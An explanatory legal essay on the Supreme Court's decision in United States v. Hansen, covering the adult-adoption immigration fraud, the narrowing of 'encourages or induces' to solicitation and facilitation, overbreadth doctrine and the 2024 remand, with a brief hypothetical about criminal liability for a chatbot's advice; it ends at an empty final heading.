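# United States v. Hansen and criminal liability for advice given by AI systems

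## The fraud, the statute and the legal terms

In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a federal law that makes it a crime to encourage a noncitizen to enter or live in the United States unlawfully. A lower court had struck the law down as a threat to free speech. The Supreme Court restored it by reading it narrowly, so that it covers only people who intend to bring about a specific unlawful act by urging it or helping with it. The Court did not discuss AI, but the decision is relevant because chatbots also give advice, some of it about illegal acts. The Court interpreted one statute and did not say what the Constitution requires of every law on harmful advice, so applying the ruling to AI means extending it beyond what the Court decided.

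### The adult-adoption scheme

Helaman Hansen, of Elk Grove, California, founded the Americans Helping America Chamber of Commerce. Between 2012 and 2016 it sold memberships in a "Migration Program", promising that adult noncitizens could become US citizens through adoption by an American. No such route exists, because an adopted person generally counts as a citizen's "child" for immigration purposes only if the adoption took place before the age of sixteen. Hansen kept selling memberships after October 2012, when the immigration agency rejected a petition for one of his customers and explained this rule to him, according to the indictment reproduced in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2023).

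The customers received real paperwork, which helps explain why the fraud lasted. California courts approved the adoptions. Customers then had to assemble a "new identity profile" that included a delayed registration of birth, a taxpayer number, a driver's licence and a library card. When doubtful customers asked to meet someone who had become a citizen this way, Hansen told them that privacy rules forbade it, but he later admitted to federal agents that nobody had become a citizen this way.

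Fees started at about $150 and eventually reached $10,000. According to the Supreme Court, Hansen drew in more than 450 people and took nearly $2 million. But Judge Ronald Gould (2022), in *United States of America v. Helaman Hansen*, gave at least 471 victims and revenue of more than $1.8 million. The U.S. Attorney's Office press release, *Elk Grove Man Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*, gave about 500 victims and more than $1 million. One couple paid $9,000 that they had saved for a house in Mexico.

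The Supreme Court case arose from what Hansen told two of these customers. Mana Nailati, a citizen of Fiji, was living in Rwanda when relatives told him about the program. He flew to Los Angeles in August 2014 and had to leave by 9 February 2015, the date stamped in his passport. Hansen's wife described adult adoption to him as the "quickest and easiest way to get citizenship here in America", and he paid $4,500 to join. A court approved his adoption that November, but he did not become a citizen. As the February date approached, Nailati asked Hansen about his visa. "[O]nce you're in the program, you're safe," Hansen replied, by Nailati's account. "Immigration cannot touch you." Nailati had left on time on two earlier visits, but this time he stayed.

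The other customer was Epeli Vosa, a citizen of Fiji and Britain who had visited the United States several times for work with the British armed forces and had always left before his permission to stay ran out. He paid $2,500. Vosa testified that he asked more than once whether he should go back to Britain before his visa expired, and that Hansen told him to carry on with the process. His visa expired in July 2014, a month after his adoption. He overstayed and paid Hansen another $1,000 in cash. *United States of America v. Helaman Hansen* (Gould, 2024) records that Hansen instead testified that in both conversations he had left the choice to the customer and recommended nothing.

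### Clause (iv)

Prosecutors said that Hansen broke 8 U.S.C. §1324(a)(1)(A)(iv) ("clause (iv)") by giving this advice. The official text, in GovInfo's *Title 8—Aliens and Nationality*, applies to anyone who "encourages or induces" a noncitizen (the statute says "alien") to "come to, enter, or reside in the United States" while "knowing or in reckless disregard of the fact" that the entry or residence is or will be unlawful. Section 1324 does not define "encourages" or "induces", and the dispute was over what those two verbs mean.

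The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain. Congress added the higher maximum in 1996. Much heavier penalties apply if the offence causes serious injury or death. Each noncitizen involved counts as a separate violation, so Hansen faced one count for Nailati and one for Vosa.

Hansen's fraud and his clause (iv) offences were legally distinct. The indictment at his arrest in February 2016, described in ICE's *Sacramento-area man charged with orchestrating adult adoption scheme to defraud undocumented immigrants* (2016), contained only fraud and conspiracy counts. The clause (iv) counts appear in a superseding indictment of March 2017. The fraud charges were for taking money by lying. Clause (iv) does not require a lie, so its words could also cover a sincere friend who gave Nailati the same advice for free. That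 possibility raised a free-speech problem that the fraud statutes did not.

### From the verdict to the Supreme Court

On 9 May 2017, after an eleven-day trial with thirty-seven witnesses, the jury convicted Hansen of twelve counts of mail fraud, three of wire fraud and the two counts under clause (iv). It also found that he had acted for private financial gain. That December, Judge Morrison England sentenced him to twenty years on each fraud count and ten years on each clause (iv) count. All the terms were to run at the same time, so the clause (iv) convictions did not lengthen his total sentence.

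Between the verdict and the sentence, Hansen's lawyers took a new argument from the case of Evelyn Sineneng-Smith, who ran an immigration consulting firm. According to Willamette Law Online's *U.S. v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020), her offence was filing clients' applications for legal status long after the deadline had passed. On her appeal, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, asked on its own initiative whether clause (iv) restricted too much speech. Hansen raised the same objection in November 2017, and the trial judge rejected it. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit held in Sineneng-Smith's case that the clause was unconstitutional.

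The Supreme Court unanimously vacated that ruling on 7 May 2020. According to SCOTUSblog's *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020), it did so because the appeals court had decided a question that Sineneng-Smith never raised. The justices did not say whether the clause was valid. The Ninth Circuit then affirmed her convictions on the arguments she had made.

Hansen, by contrast, had made the free-speech argument himself, and his appeal was still pending. On 10 February 2022 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit accepted the argument and threw out his two clause (iv) convictions, but left his fraud convictions in place. The government asked a larger bench of the same court to rehear the case. The court refused on 25 July 2022 in *United States v. Hansen* (2022), with nine judges dissenting. Earlier that month the Tenth Circuit, another federal appeals court, had also found the clause unconstitutional.

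The Supreme Court agreed to take the case in December 2022, heard argument on 27 March 2023 and reversed the Ninth Circuit on 23 June 2023 by seven votes to two. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority. Justice Clarence Thomas joined her opinion and wrote a concurrence. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor. The reversal left the statute in force, but the Ninth Circuit set aside Hansen's two convictions under it in 2024 because of an error in the jury instructions.

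### Purpose, knowledge and recklessness

That error concerned Hansen's state of mind. Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call *mens rea*, as well as a harmful act. Three levels of *mens rea* matter here, and one example illustrates all three. A man sets fire to a heap of dry leaves beside his neighbour's shed, and the shed burns down.

A man who lights a pile of leaves because he wants a shed to burn acts with *purpose*. If he only wants to get rid of the leaves, but has piled them against the shed wall and knows that the wall is practically certain to catch fire, he acts with *knowledge*, even if he would prefer the shed to survive. Suppose the pile is instead some yards away on a windy day. If he notices sparks drifting towards the shed, realises that it may catch fire, and carries on to save time, he acts with *recklessness*, the conscious disregard of a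 substantial and unjustified risk.

One crime may require different levels for different parts of the offence. Clause (iv) plainly requires at least recklessness about whether the noncitizen's entry or residence is against the law, but it does not specify the state of mind required for encouraging. Hansen's trial lawyers wanted the judge to tell the jury that Hansen must have "intended" the two men's residence to be unlawful. The prosecution objected that this would replace recklessness with intent, and called it "a dramatic reinterpretation of the statute". Judge England sided with the prosecution. Six years later, in the Supreme Court, the government argued that clause (iv) does require intent, because that reading made the law far easier to defend.

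### Solicitation and facilitation

Criminal law has long punished people who get others to commit crimes or help them do it. *Solicitation* means intentionally encouraging an unlawful act. *Facilitation*, the majority's word for what lawyers usually call aiding and abetting, means assisting a wrongdoer with the intent to further the offence.

Solicitation and facilitation differ in when liability begins. A woman who urges her brother to burn down the neighbour's shed, and means it, has committed solicitation as soon as she has spoken, even if he refuses. If she tells him where the neighbour keeps the petrol so that he can start the fire, she is guilty of facilitation only if he goes on to commit the offence. Words alone can be enough for either form of liability. Both require her to intend a particular unlawful act, so she has not committed solicitation if she only grumbles that the shed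 is an eyesore, even if her brother then burns it down.

The seven justices in the majority held that "encourages or induces" in clause (iv) refers to two old forms of criminal liability, solicitation and facilitation, and requires the same intent they do. The Ninth Circuit panel had given the verbs their everyday meanings, under which a person can encourage somebody without intending any result.

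### Overbreadth and unprotected speech

The choice between those meanings mattered because Hansen challenged clause (iv) for its effect on other people's speech. He argued that it punished so much speech protected by the First Amendment, which bars Congress from "abridging the freedom of speech", that no court could apply it to anyone, himself included. He did not claim that the Amendment protected his own words to Nailati and Vosa.

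That argument would ordinarily fail, because a litigant normally cannot rely on the rights of strangers, and a person who attacks a whole statute must usually show that it has no valid application. The *overbreadth* doctrine is an exception to both rules. It allows a court to strike down an entire law that forbids a substantial amount of protected speech relative to its "plainly legitimate sweep", meaning the uses that are clearly constitutional. The unconstitutional uses must be realistic, and their number must be substantially out of proportion to the number of lawful ones. If either condition is not met, the law stands, and a speaker who thinks that a particular prosecution violates the First Amendment can bring an *as-applied challenge*, which contests that one use.

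The Ninth Circuit concluded that clause (iv) failed the comparison. Gould listed everyday speech that the ordinary meaning of "encourages" would cover, including telling a tourist that she is unlikely to face serious consequences for overstaying her visa and giving some kinds of legal advice to undocumented immigrants.

Judges disagree about whether the overbreadth doctrine should exist. Thomas wrote that it has no basis in the text or history of the First Amendment, and that it makes judges review policy and strike down laws because of hypothetical cases. Jackson defended it as a protection for people who never reach a courtroom. Someone who stays silent for fear of prosecution creates no court case, so a short list of bad prosecutions is weak evidence that a law is harmless. She cited a brief in which press-freedom advocates said the border agency had relied on clause (iv) to justify a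 watchlist that included journalists reporting on a group of migrants. Her example shows that a broadly worded criminal law can affect speakers even when nobody is charged, though Jackson conceded that nobody can know how many people have stayed silent.

To compare protected with unprotected speech, a court must first tell them apart. American law generally bars the government from punishing speech for its content, with exceptions for a few *unprotected categories*. Gould lists five: obscenity, defamation, fraud, incitement (advocacy that is both intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action) and speech integral to criminal conduct. The government may still regulate speech outside these categories, but it must justify the restriction under ordinary First Amendment standards.

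Speech on the same subject can be protected or criminal. Gould and Jackson both gave the example of a person who says to an undocumented immigrant, "I encourage you" to live in the United States, and they regarded the remark as protected because it is abstract advocacy. Advice meant to make a particular man miss his departure date is much closer to a crime, and the majority concluded that any speech clause (iv) still reaches is "speech integral to unlawful conduct".

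### Advice from an AI system

Suppose that Nailati had put his question to a chatbot, and it had told him he could safely stay. Such a chatbot is a general-purpose AI system, meaning one that answers requests on almost any subject. Its reply would resemble Hansen's advice more than a newspaper column against the visa rules, because it would address one person about a specific plan and departure date. The resemblance is weaker on intent, because it is harder to find a person who wanted the overstay. Hansen had a paying customer to keep, but the chatbot may have no aims. The company that developed it and the business that deployed it may never have seen the question, and would probably have preferred a correct answer. Nailati, the user, may be the only one in the exchange with any purpose.

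## How the Court narrowed "encourages or induces"

A company whose chatbot gave Nailati the same bad advice could reply that it never wanted him to overstay. That is a defence under clause (iv) only if the crime requires the defendant to have wanted the violation, and the text does not state such a requirement. Justice Barrett found it in the verbs "encourages" and "induces". Her argument for this reading takes up most of the majority opinion, and Justice Jackson disputed nearly every step.

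### Two meanings of the same verbs

In everyday English, "encourage" means to "inspire with courage, spirit, or hope", and "induce" means to influence or persuade. A speaker can do either by accident. Jackson observed that she might induce a listener to move to her home town just by describing its attractions. If clause (iv) uses the words in this sense, she wrote, it covers a grandmother who tells a grandchild abroad that she misses him, leading him to move to the United States illegally. It also covers a doctor who tells a patient that a treatment is easier to get in America, leading the patient to overstay a visa.

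In criminal law, "encourage" and "induce" often describe solicitation and facilitation, and on that reading the speaker must intend a particular unlawful act. The outcome depended almost entirely on whether Congress had used the verbs in this sense or their ordinary one, because of what each side had conceded. SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court narrowly interprets ban on "encouraging or inducing" immigrants* (2023) reported that the government accepted that the clause was overbroad on its ordinary meaning. Hansen conceded that he would lose if the clause covered only the solicitation and facilitation of crimes.

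American courts usually begin with ordinary meaning, and Basile (2024), in *Ordinary Meaning and Plain Meaning*, describes a canon under which judges assume it unless the context indicates otherwise. Both appeals courts that found clause (iv) unconstitutional had started there. Barrett objected that the Ninth Circuit had "stacked the deck" and should have given the specialised meaning "a fair shake". She cited an older case about the phrase "working conditions". A layman might think the phrase includes the time of day someone works, but in industrial relations it has a narrower, technical sense. Treating the two meanings equally made Barrett's task easier, because she had to show only that the criminal-law sense fitted the context better, without overcoming a presumption against it.

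### The verbs in criminal codes

Barrett's main evidence was how often criminal law uses these words. An American law dictionary of 1839 defined "abet" as to "encourage or set another on to commit a crime". The federal aiding-and-abetting statute applies to anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" an offence, and has included "induces" since 1909. The Model Penal Code, the American Law Institute's template for legislatures, defines solicitation with the verbs "command", "encourage" and "request". Every state has a similar provision containing "encourage" or "induce". Barrett applied the presumption that when Congress borrows a term with a settled legal meaning, it adopts that meaning too.

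Barrett illustrated the point with the word "attempts", which appears in the three clauses just before clause (iv). In ordinary speech, to attempt something is to try it, but in a criminal statute the word means taking "a substantial step" towards completing a crime, with the state of mind that the crime requires. She thought that "encourages or induces" also had a specialised meaning.

Jackson replied that broad words often help to define narrower ones. A dictionary may use "furniture" to define "chair", but not all furniture is chairs. So a definition of "abet" that includes "encourage" does not show that the two words mean the same thing. She added that most of the state laws on Barrett's list use the two verbs alongside narrower ones, such as "solicits" and "commands", which help to fix their meaning, while clause (iv) uses them alone. Judge Gould had made this point a year earlier in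 the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Helaman Hansen* (2022), the order refusing to rehear the case. He wrote that Judge Patrick Bumatay, the main dissenter, had not found any statute that used only these two verbs to mean aiding, abetting and soliciting.

Jackson's objection also weakens the comparison with "attempts". Attempt is the name of a crime, while encouragement is a word lawyers use mainly to explain other crimes. Two of Barrett's examples spell out the intent that she wanted to infer. New Mexico's statute includes the words "with the intent", and the Model Penal Code requires a "purpose of promoting or facilitating" the offence. Her best example is the federal aiding-and-abetting statute, which mentions no state of mind, although courts have always required one. She also had a partial answer to the furniture example, because clause (iv) punishes only the encouragement of something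 unlawful, as solicitation laws do. The other codes therefore show that a lawyer could naturally read the clause as a solicitation law, but not that Congress must have meant it as one.

According to SCOTUSblog's preview of the case, the government also warned that a broad reading of the verbs would expose other laws against encouraging crime to constitutional attack. Gould had already answered a similar warning from Bumatay by noting that many of those laws expressly mention aiding, abetting or soliciting.

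### The statute from 1885 to 1986

Both sides then turned to the history of the clause, which began as a ban on importing contract labour.

| Year | Forbidden conduct | The noncitizen's act |
|---|---|---|
| 1885 | "knowingly assisting, encouraging or soliciting" | Migrating under a labour contract |
| 1917 | "induce, assist, encourage, or solicit" | Migrating as a contract labourer |
| 1952 | "willfully or knowingly" encouraging or inducing | Entering the country unlawfully |
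| 1986 | Encouraging or inducing | Coming to, entering or residing in the country unlawfully |

Barrett began by reading the verbs in the light of the words around them, as courts often do. The 1885 law listed "encouraging" between "assisting" and "soliciting", and Congress added "induce" to the list in 1917. When Congress dropped "assist" and "solicit" in 1952, she concluded, it was simplifying the text rather than widening the crime, because the remaining verbs overlap heavily in meaning with those it removed. She found support in *United States v. Lem Hoy* (1947), in which a man was accused of writing to people in Mexico to persuade them to come and work for him. The Supreme Court had summarised the 1917 law there as covering those who "induced or encouraged", and the 1952 text resembles that summary. Hansen's reading, she objected, required Congress to have taken "a circuitous route"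 to a sweeping and constitutionally doubtful ban on speech.

Jackson called the same history "a tale of expansion". In 1952 Congress extended the law from contract labour to all unlawful entry and made the offence a felony. In 1986 it extended the law to unlawful residence. Courts usually presume that Congress intends a change in meaning when it changes a law's wording, unless it indicates otherwise, for example by labelling the amendment technical. Jackson found no such indication in 1952, and no evidence that the drafters had consulted *Lem Hoy*.

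Jackson drew a similar inference from Congress's removal of "willfully or knowingly" in 1986. The same amendment added a different mental element, knowledge or reckless disregard of the noncitizen's unlawful status, so Congress was plainly thinking about states of mind when it removed the older words. Barrett answered that the older words were unnecessary because "encourage" and "induce" already implied the intent that solicitation and facilitation require. As Jackson pointed out, that answer assumes what Barrett was trying to prove, that the verbs are technical terms.

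Jackson's account also has a gap, because Congress can apply a law to more migrants, or raise the penalty, without changing what "encourage" means. García Hernández (2024), in *The Supreme Court's Analytical Failure and Missed Opportunity*, offers a stronger version of her argument, based on the word "reside". Before 1986, prosecutors had to connect a defendant with somebody's entry into the country. Afterwards they could also pursue people who dealt with migrants already living there, such as employers and immigration lawyers. Amarante (2023), in *The Absurdity of Criminalizing Encouraging Words*, calls the majority's interpretation "tortured and strained". That is too harsh for the argument from the criminal codes, but more accurate for the argument from history. Jackson had the better case on the history alone, because Congress did delete the words, and the theory that it was only tidying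 the statute rests mostly on a phrase in a 1947 opinion.

### "Aids or abets" in the next clause

The clause immediately after clause (iv) punishes anyone who "aids or abets" the offences listed before it. Gould and Jackson both took this as a sign that Congress knew how to write an aiding-and-abetting law when it wanted one, but the amendment notes in GovInfo's *Aliens and Nationality* show that Congress added that clause in 1996, ten years after clause (iv) took its present form. A later Congress's choice of words is poor evidence of what an earlier one meant. The clauses also apply to different people, since clause (iv) covers someone who encourages the noncitizen and the aiding-and-abetting clause covers someone who helps the smuggler or the encourager.

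The same caution applies to a provision that might have helped Jackson but that neither she nor Barrett discussed. In 2005 Congress exempted religious organisations that "encourage, invite, call, allow, or enable" a noncitizen already in the country to serve as a volunteer minister or missionary. The exemption suggests that Congress thought a church's invitation might otherwise violate clause (iv). But Congress passed it long after the clause, and because it also covers transporting and harbouring, Congress may have worried mainly about churches that housed missionaries.

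Jackson's better structural point was that the penalty for solicitation usually depends on the crime solicited, while clause (iv) sets its own maximum no matter how lightly the law treats the noncitizen. The federal statute on soliciting violent crime, for example, caps the prison term at half the maximum for the crime solicited. The text of clause (iv) also does not require the noncitizen to actually enter or stay, which fits solicitation but not aiding and abetting. The clause is therefore unusual for a solicitation and facilitation law, and Barrett did not explain the mismatch in penalties.

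### Constitutional avoidance

Barrett also relied on the canon of constitutional avoidance as a fallback. Under this canon, a court should avoid a reading of a statute that raises serious constitutional doubts if another reading is "fairly possible". She wrote that the narrow reading met that test even if it was not the best one. She also noted that Hansen's position was unusual. Criminal defendants normally use the canon to narrow the law they are accused of breaking, but Hansen argued for the widest reading available, because only a very broad law can fail for overbreadth. Barrett called this approach a canon of "constitutional collision", a name she borrowed from Bumatay.

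Jackson applied a test that sounds more demanding, writing that a court may narrow a statute only if the text is "readily susceptible" to the narrower meaning, and that a court that goes further is doing Congress's job. The wording of both tests comes from the Supreme Court's precedents. She thought narrowing a statute was especially unwise in overbreadth cases, because if judges repair careless laws, Congress has less reason to write careful ones, and the broad words remain in the code for ordinary people to read. EFF, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief for Hansen, similarly complained that the public must now comply with criminal laws written in language most non-lawyers cannot know. Barrett replied to Jackson that no precedent gives the canon less force in an overbreadth case.

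Constitutional avoidance probably did more to decide the case than its place as a fallback suggests. Judge Daniel Collins, who also dissented in the Ninth Circuit, rested the same narrow reading on it. Among the ruling's critics, Amarante believes that avoidance drove the majority's interpretation, and García Hernández thinks that relying on it openly would have been stronger and more honest than arguing from history. But avoidance only lets a court choose between readings that the words can bear, so the Court first needed evidence that the narrow reading was one of them. The criminal codes provide that evidence. Together these two steps are enough to support the result, and Barrett could have left out "attempts", *Lem Hoy* and the theory of tidying. Without avoidance the case would have been close, because Jackson could rely on the deletions and on the usual preference for ordinary meaning.

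The narrow result was not unusual for the Court at that time. The Congressional Research Service (2023) listed *Hansen* with three other decisions from the same term in which the justices read criminal laws or concepts narrowly. But Barrett's reading depended on "encourages" and "induces", two verbs that criminal lawyers have used for centuries. If a legislature wrote a law on harmful AI advice with a verb like "provides", and expressly made recklessness sufficient for liability, a court could not read an intent requirement into the verb in the same way.

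### The overbreadth comparison

After narrowing the verbs, Barrett compared the clause's lawful and unlawful uses in only a few pages. Hansen did not dispute that clause (iv) covers a great deal of conduct that involves no expression. Barrett cited cases about smuggling people into the country, supplying counterfeit immigration papers and issuing fraudulent Social Security numbers. Bumatay had listed others, involving sham marriages, visas for jobs that did not exist and a boat trip from the Bahamas.

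Barrett wrote that the other side of the ledger, the protected speech that the clause would punish, was "pretty much blank". Hansen had not identified one prosecution for protected expression in the seventy years between 1952, when Congress enacted the clause's immediate predecessor, and the decision in June 2023. He instead offered hypothetical defendants, including a columnist who criticises the immigration system, a minister who welcomes undocumented people into a congregation, and an official who tells undocumented people to take shelter during a natural disaster. Barrett answered that Hansen had not tested any of these examples against the elements of solicitation or facilitation, above all the intent to bring about a specific unlawful act.

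Hansen's remaining argument was that the narrowed clause still covered some protected speech because some immigration violations are civil, not criminal. Barrett did not decide whether he was right. She held that even if he was, the clause covered too little protected speech, relative to its lawful applications, to justify invalidating the whole statute, and that anyone prosecuted for such speech could bring an as-applied challenge.

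Gould had objected that the smuggling cases exaggerate what the country would lose without clause (iv), since other criminal provisions were available in all seven cases on Bumatay's list. The objection is fair about the consequences of striking down the clause, but it does not change the comparison. The overbreadth test depends on how much a law validly covers, and a valid use remains valid when another law covers it too.

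The near absence of prosecutions for protected speech under clause (iv) deserves more suspicion. In *United States v. Henderson* (2012), prosecutors used the clause against Lorraine Henderson, a senior border official in New England who employed an undocumented house cleaner. Henderson kept the woman on after learning of her status, asked a subordinate about the cleaner's legal situation and passed on the answer. According to García Hernández, the government told the court that an immigration lawyer would also commit the crime by advising an undocumented client to stay because a client who left could not return to seek legal status. The judge overturned Henderson's conviction, and the government never retried her. Henderson was not prosecuted for speech alone, since she also employed the cleaner, but the government's claim about lawyers shows that prosecutors had argued for a broad reading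 of the clause in court.

Justice Thomas joined Barrett's opinion but wanted the Court to reconsider the overbreadth doctrine. He wrote that judges who use the doctrine act like New York's Council of Revision, created in 1777, which could veto bills it considered unconstitutional or bad policy. He noted that the framers of the US Constitution rejected a federal version four times. No other justice joined him, and the majority kept the doctrine. After the oral argument, SCOTUSblog had suggested that a slim majority might restrict or abolish it.

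### Speech that people decide not to risk

The lack of past prosecutions did little to reassure Jackson. The Court had rejected the same argument in *United States v. Stevens* (2010), when the government defended a law on depictions of animal cruelty by promising to enforce it with restraint. She also had doubts because the government had changed its position on intent since Hansen's trial, and a person deciding whether to speak cannot safely rely on a position that the government may abandon.

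She also described uses of the clause outside the courtroom. One, taken from a brief by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, was the border agency's watchlist. The agency allegedly compiled dossiers on the journalists it had listed and singled them out for special screening. In the other, members of Congress told three religious organisations, which help undocumented immigrants, to preserve their records for a possible investigation, and used the statute's word "encourage" to describe what the organisations might be doing. Barrett's comparison did not include these episodes because they were not prosecutions.

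These episodes are good evidence that officials had read clause (iv) broadly. They are weaker evidence against the clause as the Court narrowed it, because both happened before the ruling, and a reporter who describes a group of migrants is not soliciting a crime. An agency that follows *Hansen* could not justify the same list the same way. Jackson still worried that many people would never learn of the change. Anyone who looks up the statute will still find the word "encourages" without the Court's limits.

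García Hernández argues that the ruling left immigrants' advocates to guess at their own legal risk, and his main example is the lawyer from the *Henderson* argument. Some undocumented people can become permanent residents through adjustment of status, but only from inside the United States. A lawyer who explains the process must therefore advise the client to stay, even though the client has no permission to be in the country in the meantime. The majority did not say whether that advice is a crime. Its intent requirement helps Hansen's columnist and minister more than it helps this lawyer, who does want a particular client to stay.

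Collins had suggested a reading that would protect a lawyer whose client already lives in the country unlawfully. People do not normally speak of "inducing" someone to do what he is already doing, he wrote, so the clause is best read to cover only those who lead a noncitizen into an unlawful stay that has not yet begun. That reading would still cover Hansen, because Nailati and Vosa held valid visas when he advised them to stay. Jackson endorsed the suggestion in a footnote, but the majority neither adopted nor rejected it.

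## What the government must prove about intent

Justice Barrett's reading kept clause (iv) in force but revealed a mistake in Hansen's trial. The jury had to find that Hansen had encouraged Nailati and Vosa to stay, and that he knew or recklessly disregarded the fact that staying would be unlawful, but it did not have to find that he wanted them to overstay.

### The elements of the crime

Since *Hansen*, a prosecutor must prove four main things: that the defendant encouraged or helped someone; that the encouragement or help concerned a specific unlawful act by a particular person, such as Nailati's staying past 9 February 2015; that the defendant's purpose was for this act to happen; and that he knew the act was or would be illegal, or recklessly disregarded that fact.

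The Ninth Circuit's *7.4 Alien—Encouraging Illegal Entry*, a model instruction that trial judges can read to juries, has a blank for the noncitizen's name, so the jury has to think about a particular person. It includes the purpose requirement in its definition of "encourage or induce", which means "the intentional encouragement of an unlawful act", or helping a wrongdoer with the intent to further an offence. An earlier Ninth Circuit commentary on the crime gave "encourage" the dictionary meaning that the Supreme Court rejected.

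According to the current commentary, the prosecutor does not have to prove that the defendant used fraud or false documents, and clause (iv) can apply even if the noncitizen got a legitimate benefit from the help. The prosecutor apparently does not have to prove that the defendant's words changed anyone's mind either. At oral argument, Justice Sotomayor asked whether the government must show that the words caused the person to remain. Brian Fletcher, arguing for the government, answered that aiding and abetting has never required this, and Justice Barrett's opinion did not add such a requirement.

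### Knowing or disregarding that the act is illegal

Barrett described in two ways the state of mind a defendant must have about whether the encouraged act is illegal. In summing up, she wrote that clause (iv) covers only the purposeful solicitation and facilitation of "specific acts known to violate federal law". But the statute also covers people who act in "reckless disregard" of the illegality, and she had quoted those words shortly before without narrowing them.

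Suppose a woman urges her cousin to stay with her for another year. She suspects that his visa has run out, but she does not ask because she would rather not know. She intends for him to stay, but she is only reckless about whether his stay is lawful. She could be guilty under the statute's wording, but not under Barrett's summary.

The statute's wording is the safer guide. Barrett explained that many criminal laws require a defendant to know the facts but not the law, so Congress had a reason to spell out a mental state about illegality in clause (iv). She gave no sign that she meant to remove reckless disregard from that clause. The current model instruction also lets the judge choose between "knew" and "acted in reckless disregard". A defendant could still quote the summary in his favour, but he would be asking a court to let one loose phrase override the statute.

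The government must prove that the woman wanted her cousin to stay. Recklessness is enough only on the question of whether his stay breaks the law, so it does not weaken the purpose requirement.

### *Rosemond* and the intent of a helper

Barrett relied partly on *Rosemond v. United States* (Kagan, 2014) for the meaning of intent. Justus Rosemond and two others drove to a park to sell a pound of marijuana. A buyer punched one of the sellers and ran off with the drugs, and someone from the sellers' car fired several shots. Witnesses disagreed about whether Rosemond or one of his companions was the gunman. Prosecutors therefore argued that even if Rosemond had not fired, he had aided and abetted the use of a gun in a drug crime.

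Kagan wrote that the act of help can be small and need not assist every part of the crime. But the intent must cover the whole offence, which in Rosemond's case was an armed drug sale rather than just a drug sale. She took her description of that intent from Judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1938 that a helper must join in the crime because he wants it to happen, and must "seek by his action to make it succeed".

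Hand's words seem to require desire, but in Kagan's view, a person who actively takes part in a crime, knowing its extent and character, intends that crime. She gave the example of a getaway driver who argues for robbing a convenience store but goes along when his partners choose a bank. He intends the bank robbery, whether he joins in "with a happy heart or a sense of foreboding".

A defendant accused of aiding a crime must have learned of the plan early enough to do something about it, such as walk away. Rosemond's trial judge had told the jury only that Rosemond must have known that his companion "used a firearm". The jury could have convicted him even if he first learned of the gun when it went off, so the Supreme Court sent the case back.

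Knowledge can be enough to show intent for active participants, but the law is less settled for outsiders. In a footnote to her opinion, Kagan mentioned a gun-shop owner who sells a weapon to a criminal "knowing but not caring how the gun will be used". She declined to say what facts, if any, would show that he intended to aid the crime. Justice Scalia joined her opinion except for that footnote and the one before it.

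An adviser is often more like the shop owner than the getaway driver. She may know what the listener will probably do with her answer but have no stake in the result. A company whose chatbot answers strangers may be in a similar position.

Barrett's language favours requiring purpose in such cases. She wrote that solicitation and facilitation require a defendant to "specifically intend that a particular act be carried out", and she called the conduct clause (iv) covers "purposeful". Someone who merely foresees an overstay should therefore fall outside the clause. But Barrett did not discuss the shop owner. She also cited *Rosemond* with approval, so a prosecutor could still argue that an adviser who knew enough had joined the venture.

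At oral argument the government took the narrower view. Justice Kavanaugh asked about charities that give food and shelter to people who are in the country unlawfully, and Justice Jackson asked about a charity that serves only those people. Such a charity knows that its help makes it easier for them to stay. Fletcher replied that its purpose still would not be to keep people in the country "when they would otherwise leave".

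Purpose is different from motive. In a partial dissent in *Rosemond*, Justice Samuel Alito gave the example of Jean Valjean, who steals bread in *Les Misérables* to feed a starving family. Valjean's motive is kind, but he intends to steal. Kagan agreed that a person can intend an act while doing it only to avoid something worse. Under clause (iv), the prosecutor must therefore prove that the defendant wanted someone to stay, but not that his reason was bad, and a good reason is not a defence in itself.

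### The new ruling on Hansen's convictions

Kavanaugh told Fletcher at the argument that the government probably had "a problem on the jury instructions". Fletcher agreed that the Ninth Circuit should deal with it. He said the prosecutors' choice was reasonable in 2017 because they had relied on that court's model instruction and nobody seriously argued that the First Amendment protected what Hansen had said.

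The Ninth Circuit revised its model jury instruction in August 2023, heard argument in March 2024 and ruled on 3 April. In *USA v. Hansen*, Gould (2024) compared the instruction Hansen had proposed with the one the jury received.

| Instruction | Encouraging the stay | Illegality of the stay |
|---|---|---|
| Hansen's proposal | "substantially encouraged or induced" | Hansen "intended" the stay to be unlawful |
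| Given to the jury | "encouraged or induced", with no intent requirement | Hansen knew or recklessly disregarded it |
| Revised model | Intentional encouragement, or help with intent to further an offence | The defendant knew or recklessly disregarded it |

Hansen was right that the instruction lacked an intent element, but the element he proposed differed from the one the Supreme Court later adopted. He had asked for intent about the illegality of the stay, whereas the Court required intent that the stay happen and left the statute's wording on illegality alone. Because of this difference, Fletcher answered "Not quite" when Sotomayor suggested at the argument that Hansen had already asked for an intent requirement.

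On remand, nobody disputed that the jury instruction was faulty. The remaining issue was whether the error was harmless, meaning that it was clear beyond a reasonable doubt that a correctly instructed jury would still have convicted. If so, an appeals court can uphold the conviction. The government has a heavy burden when the judge left out an element of the crime, and under Ninth Circuit precedent it cannot meet that burden if the evidence on that element is "neither overwhelming nor uncontested".

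The evidence about Hansen's intent was contested. The two customers described his reassurances, but Hansen testified that he had left the choice to them. A juror who believed him could have concluded that he did not intend either man to overstay, but the instruction did not require jurors to decide what he intended. Gould held that the error was not harmless, citing the conflicting testimony and the central place of *mens rea* in a criminal conviction.

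The jury's findings that Hansen committed fifteen counts of fraud and acted for financial gain do not settle the missing element, because he could have wanted his customers' money without caring where they lived. Fletcher told the justices that both men would have left if Hansen had not assured them that they could stay. That is stronger evidence of intent, but it shows the effect of Hansen's words more directly than it shows what he wanted.

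The panel vacated the two clause (iv) convictions and sent those counts back to the trial court. It did not decide whether the evidence could support a conviction under the correct instruction. It also did not address Hansen's arguments that the clause was too vague or unconstitutional as applied to him. His fraud convictions and the twenty-year sentences for them stood.

The 2024 decision corrected the instruction but did little to explain how a jury should apply it in difficult cases. The Ninth Circuit commentary, last updated in August 2026, cites only the two *Hansen* decisions for the intent requirement. Most of the available examples are hypotheticals from the Supreme Court argument and opinions.

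### Applying the elements to the hypothetical speakers

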